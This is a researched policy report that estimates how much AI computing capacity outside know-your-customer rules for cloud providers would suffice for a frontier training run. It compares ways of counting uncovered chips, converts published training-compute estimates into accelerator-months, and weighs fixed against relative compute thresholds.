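# How much computing capacity outside customer-screening rules is enough for a frontier AI training run

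## What uncovered capacity is and how it is counted

Customer screening for computing providers is a proposed form of AI regulation. Companies that develop the largest AI models need tens of thousands of specialised chips at once, and many rent them from cloud companies. A government that wants to know who is training such models can therefore require cloud providers to identify their customers and, in some versions of the proposal, to tell the government when a customer uses a great deal of computing. These proposals are called "know your customer" (KYC) rules, after the similar rules that banks have long followed to guard against money laundering.

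A customer can rent chips on another continent over the internet, but a state can bind only the providers within its legal reach. If some states adopt customer-screening rules and others don't, some operators will not be legally required to give anyone information about their customers. The amount of this uncovered capacity needed to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence, depends partly on how the capacity is counted. There are at least three reasonable ways to count it.

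### What the duty asks of a provider

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that providers collect each customer's name, proof of incorporation and list of directors. They would also identify the beneficial owners, whom US financial rules define as the people who exercise substantial control over a company or own at least 25 percent of it, and check all this against government registers. The customer would explain in general terms what the computing is for, and the provider would watch for use that doesn't match, such as activity that looks like training from a customer who said it planned to run a finished model. The provider would also keep records and report customers who match a "high-risk" profile supplied by the government.

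The scheme would apply only above a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount of computing used to train models such as GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, so that it would cover only a handful of customers. They accept that smaller models can also be dangerous, for instance in biochemistry, but think a threshold low enough to catch those would produce too many reports for the government to handle. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they could work out each customer's total from their invoices without looking at anyone's code or data.

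*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes more duties for cloud providers, including verifying what developers report to the government and cutting off customers who break the rules. The United States went partway towards such a scheme with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It directed the government to require cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. The requirement did not cover domestic customers, and President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

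Many developers own their data centres or have an exclusive partner, so they may never appear as ordinary customers. Both groups of researchers want the screening duty to cover this in-house computing too. Where it does not, even a state that has adopted the duty has capacity outside it. "Uncovered capacity" here means all AI computing capacity whose operator has no screening duty, for whatever reason. The "holdout gap" is the part of it that exists because some states stay outside the coalition, the group of states that apply a common duty.

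### Why some states would stay out

A state can have good economic reasons to stay out of common customer-screening rules. Heim and colleagues expect that a country acting alone, even one with as large a share of the cloud market as the United States, would push some providers and customers towards places with lighter rules. Some governments might court that business, much as Ireland used low corporate taxes to attract multinationals. Others want their own computing capacity and may see little point in common rules that make it harder to build.

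Finance has a partial answer in the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the G7 set up in 1989. It writes the common standards against money laundering and publishes a list of countries that fail to apply them. Customers from those countries then face extra checks elsewhere. Heim and colleagues would like something similar for computing, but they note that the comparison has a weakness because governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas nearly all of them want to stop organised crime and terrorist financing.

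Holdouts matter more when an agreement is more ambitious. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop scaling up AI. It estimates that a joint US–Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. Customer screening is a much smaller step than a halt. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds customer checks by computing providers in only two.

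### What the duty attaches to

A list of the states outside the coalition does not yet give the size of the gap. One also has to know which providers the coalition's duty binds. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes three handles that a government can use:

- the place of the data centre, so that the duty binds every operator on the coalition's territory;
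- the nationality of the provider, so that a company with headquarters in the coalition carries the duty to its data centres abroad;
- the origin of the chip, so that a state or company gets advanced chips only if it accepts the coalition's rules.

The size of the gap depends on what the screening duty covers. Suppose a state outside the coalition hosts 100,000 AI chips. A cloud company from the United States, which belongs to the coalition, runs 60,000 of them, all American. A local company runs 30,000 bought from the American chip designer Nvidia, and another local company runs 10,000 that contain no coalition technology. If the duty covers only chips located in coalition states, the gap is 100,000 chips. If it covers chips run by coalition companies anywhere, the gap is 40,000. If it covers all chips that contain coalition technology, the gap is 10,000.

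A rule based on a data centre's location is the narrowest option here, but the easiest to defend in law. A duty that follows companies such as Microsoft and Amazon to their data centres abroad can conflict with the host country's privacy law. The United States faced this problem over police access to data that American companies stored overseas, and Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 to settle the matter under US law. A duty that binds only the coalition's own firms also misses foreign companies that run data centres inside the coalition. A duty that travels with the chip works only while the coalition's chips are the ones that everybody wants.

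Governments can combine several grounds for coverage. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, applies to American technology in data centres "wherever located". It also adds a licence requirement for five named countries, but exempts American companies from that added requirement.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention renting out time on them. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the chips but apparently could rent them in Malaysia or Singapore, and data centres were built there to meet the demand. The Bureau of Industry and Security now maintains that the 2023 rule covered rental from the start.

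### Units

In this literature, "compute" can mean either the hardware or the amount of work the hardware does, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, explains. Work is counted in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Pistillo and colleagues compare the work done to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

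AI chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is any quantity of chips with the computing rate of one Nvidia H100, about 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. US export rules use another unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For an H100, that is about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,840. This is consistent with TechCrunch's conversion of 12 million TPP to about 750 H100s, which appears in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

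An accelerator-month is one H100-equivalent in use for a month. To get from chips and time to work done, Heim and colleagues multiply the chips' peak rate by the time the customer has them and by utilisation, the share of the peak rate that a real job achieves:

FLOP = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × seconds

One H100 running for a 30-day month at 30% utilisation performs about 8 × 10^20 FLOP (1 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.3 × 2.6 million seconds). The 30% is an assumption, and the total is proportional to it, so 40% utilisation would give about 10^21 FLOP.

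The result is an upper bound on the capacity used for any single training run. A customer with 10,000 chips may use them to train one large model, run twenty small experiments or answer users' questions, and the invoice looks the same. Heim and colleagues also note that a customer's total is an upper bound for any one job.

Precision, the number of bits per number, also changes the count. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so at the same utilisation a chip-month rises to about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. A developer who can train in 8-bit without degrading the model needs roughly half the time for the same number of operations. This makes FLOP an unreliable unit for measuring a gap, because the figure can double without anyone installing a chip. TPP hardly changes, because the bit length halves as the rate doubles.

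The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted shows why the conversion matters. It requires monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP, bans runs above 10^24, and prohibits keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. At 16-bit precision and 30% utilisation, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about 24 days and 10^24 in about six and a half years. For their own cost estimates, Scher and colleagues assumed 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, which would shorten those times to about a week and about two years. Anyone who estimates how much training a stock of chips can do has to state both assumptions, because they can change the answer by a factor of three.

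### Three measures and two countries

Total capacity counts every uncovered chip, at any location. The largest single campus counts only the biggest group of uncovered chips that share one site and one fast internal network. The third measure, accelerator-months available to one customer, is the number of uncovered chips that customer can obtain multiplied by the number of months it can keep them.

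These can differ widely. Suppose two countries stay outside the coalition. Country A has one campus of 50,000 H100-equivalents. Country B has 200,000, spread over 100 sites of 2,000 each. The table shows what they can do in 90 days at 16-bit precision and 30% utilisation.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity (H100-equivalents) | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Largest campus (H100-equivalents) | 50,000 | 2,000 |
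| Work in 90 days, all sites together | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Work in 90 days, largest campus | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Accelerator-months in 90 days, all sites | 150,000 | 600,000 |
| Accelerator-months one customer can obtain | unknown | unknown |

B has four times A's total capacity, but A's largest campus has 25 times the capacity of B's largest. A useful threshold for comparing them is 10^26 FLOP, above which Executive Order 14110 required developers to report a training run, though this is not an estimate of what the largest runs use. A's campus would reach that threshold in about 77 days. One of B's sites would need more than five years, by which time the model would be out of date. All of B's sites together would need about 19 days if they could work on one model as a single campus does. Whether A or B is the greater concern therefore depends on whether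 B's sites can work together in this way.

Accelerator-months do not yet rank A and B, because the amount one customer can get depends on the rental terms and on what is still available. If A's owner rents out the campus in lots of 1,000 chips and limits each customer to one lot, a customer gets 3,000 accelerator-months in 90 days. A buyer who can sign up ten of the hundred sites in B gets 60,000. But if A's owner leases the whole campus to one tenant, and the operators in B have sold out everywhere except at a single site, the tenant in A gets 150,000 accelerator-months and the buyer in B gets 6,000.

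A and B have the same kind of chip, but B has four times as many, so one buyer can get more chips from B whenever the share it can get there is more than a quarter of the share it can get in A. Working out those shares requires knowing who already holds the leases and how much the operators have left to sell.

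## How much computing a frontier training run uses, and how the amount changes

The largest training run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates that the run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 30% utilisation, country A's campus of 50,000 H100-equivalents would need about 13 months to complete it. The same campus could train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, in two and a half days, since that run took only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Whether a country has enough capacity therefore depends on which run is meant, because the Grok 4 run was about 150 times the size of the DeepSeek-V3 run.

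### Where the estimates come from

Developers often don't report how much computing they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it fills in its database, describes several methods. Epoch AI prefers to count operations, which it can do when a developer has published the model's design and the amount of training data.

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about two operations for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Training also needs a pass in the opposite direction, to work out how to change the parameters, and that pass costs about twice as much. The total is therefore six operations per parameter per token:

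FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens × passes over the data

Training a model with 40 billion parameters on one pass through 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, Epoch AI counts only the active ones.

If a model's design is secret, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak rate, their utilisation and the training time. It takes 30–50% as the typical utilisation of a large run. If the hardware is secret too, Epoch AI can estimate compute from the model's test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose scores and training compute it knows. This overestimates the compute used by a developer with unusually efficient methods. Epoch AI tries to limit the error by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency.

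These estimates have wide margins of error. Epoch AI labels each one according to its 90% interval, which extends in either direction by a factor of 3 for "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". It puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. It puts Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP but labels that figure speculative. The interval therefore runs from about 5 × 10^24, not much more than the estimate for DeepSeek-V3, to almost 5 × 10^27, about nine times the estimate for Grok 4.

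The table converts the main published estimates to accelerator-months at about 8 × 10^20 FLOP per H100-month, assuming 30% utilisation at 16-bit precision.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-months at 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4,100 |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10^24 | 6,300 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.3 × 10^25 | 79,000 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 190,000 |
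| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 4 × 10^26 | 500,000 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 630,000 |

The two smallest are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their figures rest on *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The paper gives about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3. In an essay written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI says that the further training of R1-Zero, a sibling of R1, used one-fifth as much computing as the pre-training of the base model. If the same holds for R1, that leaves about 3.3 × 10^24 of R1's total for DeepSeek-V3.

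The figures for GPT-5 (10^25.8 FLOP) and GPT-4.5 (10^26.6 FLOP) are weaker evidence because they come from *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reprints Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) supports their order. It says GPT-5 very likely used less computing than GPT-4.5, but it gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5.

Estimates for 2026 are scarce. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, more than a year after its release. Apparently nobody has published an estimate for closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, both of which appear in a November 2026 test in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The best available figure for recent frontier language models is a rough one from Epoch AI, which wrote in July 2026 that training one takes around 10^26 operations.

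The runs behind the newest models could be much larger than Grok 4's without outsiders noticing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and had split its computing that year roughly evenly between research and serving customers. Half of that capacity could do the work of Grok 4's training run in about three weeks.

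### How far to trust the conversion

The last column of the table assumes 30% utilisation, but there is some evidence that good developers do better. *Thomson* (2026) reports measured utilisation for a language model that its developers made by training an existing model further. Thomson-1.0-Large took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s. A B200 has about 2.25 times the 16-bit rate of an H100, so this comes to about 275 H100-months, compared with about 580 under the 30% assumption. Utilisation reached 85% while the model processed long stretches of text, and 56% in one stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score.

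However, Thomson's run was about a thousandth the size of Grok 4's. Chips spend more time waiting for data from each other when tens of thousands are connected, so it would be unwise to assume 85% for a frontier run. The developers also measured these rates on a smaller model and applied them to the large one.

Epoch AI also has an estimate for Grok 4 that doesn't need the conversion: the run used 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. That is about 340,000 H100-months, little more than half the 630,000 in the table. If both the hours and the 5 × 10^26 FLOP are right, utilisation was about 56%, somewhat above Epoch AI's typical range. Both the hours and the FLOP are uncertain, because Epoch AI started from what it knew about Grok 3, the previous model, and made assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up.

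Country A's campus would need about seven months to reach 340,000 and 13 months to reach 630,000. The lower figure is safer for a coalition to plan with, because underestimating a country's ability to train such a model is a worse mistake than overestimating it.

Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, that GPT-4.5's training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days. That is between 120,000 and 550,000 H100-months. Even at full speed, 120,000 H100-months yields only about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 16-bit precision, which is less than the 4 × 10^26 in the reprinted database. The two estimates can agree only if the run was towards the large end of that range, or if OpenAI did part of the training in 8-bit.

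Converting FLOP to accelerator-months is becoming harder as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time writing answers, which keeps the chips less busy than reading does. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning, against 15–35% for pre-training on the chips in their Chinese examples. Thomson's figure of 56% shows how wide the range is. At 10% utilisation, a given number of FLOP takes three times as many accelerator-months as in the table.

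Epoch AI's totals also leave out some of the computing that improves a model. They include pre-training and later training, but not the computing used to generate artificial training data or to build the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating artificial data took about a quarter of the pre-training computing budget, which is unusually high. If a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a large "teacher" model, the smaller model's total also excludes the computing used to train the teacher.

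### The final run and the work before it

A developer does a great deal of computing before the run that produces the released model, including small-scale experiments, data preparation and training models that it never releases. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 9.6%, went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess over how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs.

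Denain and Wu checked whether this was peculiar to OpenAI by looking at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They converted the training compute of each company's released models to dollars, under a range of assumptions about utilisation and rental prices, and compared the result with the disclosed total. Final runs came to 22.6% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent in a year and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share relies on a rough estimate for its video model Hailuo 02, and without the Hailuo models it drops to about 12%.

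A developer's whole research budget was therefore between four and ten times the cost of its final runs. Denain and Wu point out that these figures compare spending, not computing operations. Chips sit idle more during research, while people wait between experiments or fix failed jobs. But spending is the better guide for measuring a gap in customer screening, because a developer has to rent the idle chips too.

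A newcomer may not need all of this computing. Denain and Wu think that a company behind the frontier should be able to skip many experiments by reading what the leaders publish, training on the output of their models, or simply learning that something is possible. MiniMax's spending is consistent with this, as it has the highest share going to final runs. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models to learn from them. Z.ai's spending is less consistent with the idea, as its share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

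The two Chinese budgets are more useful as totals. At $2 per H100-hour, MiniMax's $141 million would buy about 98,000 accelerator-months and Z.ai's $216 million about 150,000. Denain and Wu allow for prices from $1.50 to $3, which would put MiniMax between 65,000 and 130,000 and Z.ai between 100,000 and 200,000. Z.ai's figure excludes hardware the company owns. So a newcomer following the frontier at a distance, as these companies do, needs something like 100,000 to 150,000 accelerator-months a year, or 8,000 to 12,500 chips in constant use.

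A newcomer needs 340,000 to 630,000 accelerator-months for the final run alone if that run is the size of Grok 4's. Its total would be 1.5 to 2.8 million accelerator-months if it uses as little computing beyond the final run, proportionally, as MiniMax, or 3.5 to 6.6 million if it explores as much as OpenAI did in 2024. The final run's computing is the minimum, and about four times that amount seems a fair guess for a newcomer who copies well.

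The final run needs a great many chips at the same time, so it is the total to compare with the largest campus. A developer can spread its experiments over a year and several sites, so the whole computing budget is the total to compare with the accelerator-months that a customer can obtain. The two totals don't always rise together. OpenAI's spending on computing for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, although GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's.

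### Matching the record

"Enough" can mean enough to match the largest training run at the time, and that amount has risen quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found growth of four- to fivefold a year. The compute used to train the five largest models has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020.

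Developers increased the computation in record training runs by using more chips, better chips and longer runs. Because H100-equivalents already account for differences in chip performance, the H100-equivalent-months in a record run grow as fast as the FLOP, provided that utilisation and precision stay the same.

Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, but developers can't keep lengthening them. Runs longer than about nine months seem uneconomic, because chips and methods improve so fast that a developer who waits gets more for the same money. The trend would reach that limit around 2027, after which developers will have to add chips faster or accept slower growth. Finishing Grok 4's run within nine months would take an estimated 38,000 to 70,000 chips, so whether country A's 50,000 are enough depends on utilisation.

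It is unclear whether the record for computing used in a training run has kept growing. Growth of fivefold a year would have led to a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, but no public estimate is close to that. Part of the explanation is that developers found a cheaper way to improve their models. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for later training. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning techniques then let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. For example, a model that took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training would need only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training. Transformer, a news outlet on AI, reported in 2025 that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training if OpenAI had scaled it up as it did earlier generations.

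Epoch AI expected this pause to end. Computing for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, and once it is as large as pre-training, it can't keep growing that fast without enormous budgets. Spending on chips has not paused. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and that its spending grows fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. The record for computing used in a training run has probably risen since Grok 4, but nobody outside the laboratories can say by how much.

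If the record returns to fivefold annual growth, uncovered capacity will probably grow more slowly than the record. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Country A's campus now has 24% of the 210,000 chips needed to do Grok 4's training run in 90 days. If the campus also grew 2.5-fold a year, it would have 310,000 chips in two years, but a record run in the same time would need over 5 million, so A's share would fall to 6%. A coalition concerned only with record runs would therefore have a smaller gap in its coverage even if no other state joined.

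### Matching a fixed level of ability

"Enough" can also mean enough to train a model as capable as an existing one. This amount falls over time as developers find better methods and data, which researchers call algorithmic progress. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. MIRI, where Barnett works, takes the low figure from Ho and colleagues (2024) and adds that the trend in more recent data appears much faster.

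Some of this spread probably comes from what people compare. Some estimate how far improved methods reduce the computing that a leading developer needs. Others take the first model that reached some level of ability and look for the smallest later run that matched it. The second rate tends to be much higher, because the later developer can also copy a recipe that somebody else paid to discover and train on the output of earlier models. DistilBERT, an early example of training on another model's output, learned to imitate a language model called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of BERT's training compute, not counting the compute that went into BERT itself.

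The period measured also matters, because a measurement that spans the arrival of reasoning training in late 2024 will include a large one-off saving. The training compute estimates that Epoch AI derives from test scores already assume a relation between compute and ability, so they can't be evidence of how that relation changes. Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude them from such analyses.

One comparison gives a rate near the low end. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-V3 used about a tenth of the compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. If the two models were equally capable, the compute needed to reach that capability fell by a factor of a little under four each year. The true rate was higher if DeepSeek-V3 was the better model. Its scores suggest it was, since they came within about ten points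 of those of GPT-4o, GPT-4's stronger successor. But Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute is speculative, so the comparison is weak evidence.

The catching-up rate matters more for a gap in customer screening, because a newcomer outside the coalition would be catching up. The table shows how many H100-equivalents a run the size of Grok 4's would need to finish in 90 days under a low and a high rate.

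| Aim | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the record, which grows 5-fold a year | 210,000 | 1,050,000 | 5,250,000 |
| Match the original model, compute falls 3-fold a year | 210,000 | 70,000 | 23,000 |
| Match the original model, compute falls 60-fold a year | 210,000 | 3,500 | 58 |

At the low rate, country A's 50,000-chip campus could match the original model after about 16 months, while one of B's 2,000-chip sites would need more than four years. At the high rate, A would need four months and a single site in B would need 14 months. So at the high rate, B could match the original model in little more than a year, even if its 100 scattered sites can't work together.

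The figure of 58 chips in the last cell is hard to believe, because a newcomer can copy the leaders' recipe or learn from their models only once. After that it has to wait for new ideas like everyone else. If the first year brings a 60-fold saving and the second a 3-fold one, the newcomer needs about 1,200 chips, which is still fewer than B has at each site.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

Governments face the same choice when they decide which models a rule should cover. An absolute threshold is a fixed number of FLOP. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25, and the US AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 used 10^26. At 30% utilisation, reaching these thresholds takes about 12,500 and 125,000 accelerator-months, respectively. As runs grow, more models exceed a fixed threshold.

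Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many AI models will exceed given amounts of training computation. Using Epoch AI's data on 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023, they projected that total AI computing would grow about fourfold a year, then divided the training share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in past years. By the end of 2028 they expect 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). Their median for the end of 2026 is 24 models above 10^26. Epoch AI separately projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

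Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold that moves with the record for training compute, which they call "frontier-connected". In their example, a regulator identifies the largest model at the start of a three-month period, and its rules apply to any model trained in that period with at least a tenth of that model's compute. They forecast a median of 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with wide intervals, such as 6 to 29 in 2026. Past counts fell within their forecasting model's intervals, but some were far from its median. In 2021, 19 models were within a factor of ten of the record, while the forecasting model's median was 9.

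Kumar and Manning assume that compute will be divided among models in the same proportions relative to the largest one as before, so the number of models they forecast near the top can hardly change. The actual number would change if one developer pulled far ahead of the rest, or if many developers stopped short of the largest possible run, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

With Grok 4 as the largest known training run, the relative threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 63,000 accelerator-months at 30% utilisation. A run of that size would use almost two-thirds of the computing MiniMax can buy in a year with its research budget. GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at its release, is only slightly above the threshold, at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If another developer revealed a run five times the size of Grok 4's, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a new model with GPT-5's compute and abilities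 would no longer count as near the frontier. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are already far below the current threshold, although MIRI describes both as near-frontier models.

A relative threshold also requires knowing how much compute the largest run to date used. The largest run in public estimates dates from July 2025, so a government relying on those estimates would probably set the threshold too low and cover more runs than it meant to. It could avoid this only if developers told it how much compute their largest runs used.

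## The case for counting total capacity

A government that has decided which training run worries it must compare that run with the capacity outside its rules. The simplest way is to add up every uncovered chip. People who prefer this measure point out that control of the chips, and the connections between them, can change. A developer can rent from several operators at once, buy a competitor's data centre or connect separate sites, and a state can take over data centres on its territory. None of this adds chips, so the total limits the largest run that anyone could do outside the rules.

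Koopmanschap and Barten start from this idea when they compare international agreements. They want monitoring to cover every combination of chips that could exceed the agreed limit on computing. Scher and colleagues discuss a related worry about their own draft agreement, which leaves existing chips in use. A country that abandoned the agreement might be able to start a large training run soon afterwards, whereas a country without chips might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure.

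### The total as an upper bound

To get the limit, assume that one developer has all the uncovered chips and wastes none of their time:

largest possible run = number of chips × peak rate × longest plausible time

The formula has no utilisation term because the limit has to hold even for a developer that achieves full utilisation. For the same reason, it should use the 8-bit rate, about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s for an H100. Nine months is a reasonable maximum length for a run, since longer runs seem uneconomic. One H100-equivalent could do at most 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP in that time, so Grok 4's run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need at least 10,700 H100-equivalents.

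Operators may also install more chips during the run. In August 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that Epoch AI forecast the number of AI chips in the world would double about every nine months. If uncovered capacity grows that fast, it averages 1.44 times its starting size over the run, so a starting capacity below about 7,400 H100-equivalents is too small for Grok 4's run. It doesn't matter who owns the chips, how many sites they occupy or on what terms operators rent them out, so a coalition can reach this conclusion without seeing any leases.

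A total above 7,400 is much less useful to the coalition, because a total can prove that a gap is safe but not that it is dangerous. At 30% utilisation in 16-bit, the run needs about 70,000 chips, all available to one developer and able to work together on one model. Country B has nearly three times as many, but the coalition can't tell from the total alone whether its scattered sites could do the run.

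The safe total also depends on the training run. It is about 740 H100-equivalents for a near-frontier run a tenth the size of Grok 4's. The safe total for a fixed level of model ability falls by a factor of at least three each year.

### The world's stock and who owns it

Epoch AI estimates the number of AI chips from chipmakers' revenue, analysts' figures and press reports, then allocates the chips to owners. In the version that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents, which fits Epoch AI's other figures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to Chinese companies and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners.

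Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, have over 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, mostly from chips it designed itself.

Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. That year ended in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Russian article about the same analysis, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). If growth was even, the world's stock rose from 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 32 million by the middle of 2026. The 20.2 million figure is still better for working out shares, because Epoch AI's breakdown by owner stops at the end of 2025.

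Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when its maker books the revenue, which can be months before the chip runs in a data centre. The count therefore overstates the capacity already in use, which is harmless for an upper bound. Other errors make the count too low. It leaves out unsold stock and covers only the leading chips of five makers. It also converts chips by their 8-bit rate, so a chip that matches an H100 in 16-bit but can't work in 8-bit counts as only half an H100-equivalent. A coalition worried about 16-bit training would have to count that chip in full.

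One practical reason to count total capacity is that outsiders can estimate it fairly well. Epoch AI could trace 78% of the chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had identified the data centres housing only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large data centres.

### Owner and location

A chip's owner and its location can put it under different governments. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft as Microsoft's, even if the data centre is abroad. American companies as large as Microsoft often build in other countries, so counting by owner gives a different gap from counting by location.

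Epoch AI estimated where AI computing power is located using customs records, which work well because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. It found that the United States has received 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has received about 10% of the computing power but has 18% of the chips, many of which are slower models.

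China's share by location, 10%, is about twice its share by ownership. The two estimates cover different periods and use different methods, so the gap doesn't show that foreign companies own half the computing power in China. Epoch AI's Chinese total also excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

If both the United States and China joined a coalition, the other countries would host about 18% of the stock, or 3.6 million H100-equivalents. Counting by owner instead gives the 3.36 million that Epoch AI attributes to "Other" owners. These numbers are close by coincidence, since they count different chips. The first includes American companies' data centres in Europe and Asia, while the second includes American owners such as the national laboratories and CoreWeave, an AI cloud company.

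CoreWeave alone could account for a good part of the second figure. Epoch AI says that CoreWeave has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity and that OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents used about 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025. At that ratio, CoreWeave would have roughly 780,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a quarter of the "Other" category. A duty on American companies would cover all of these chips.

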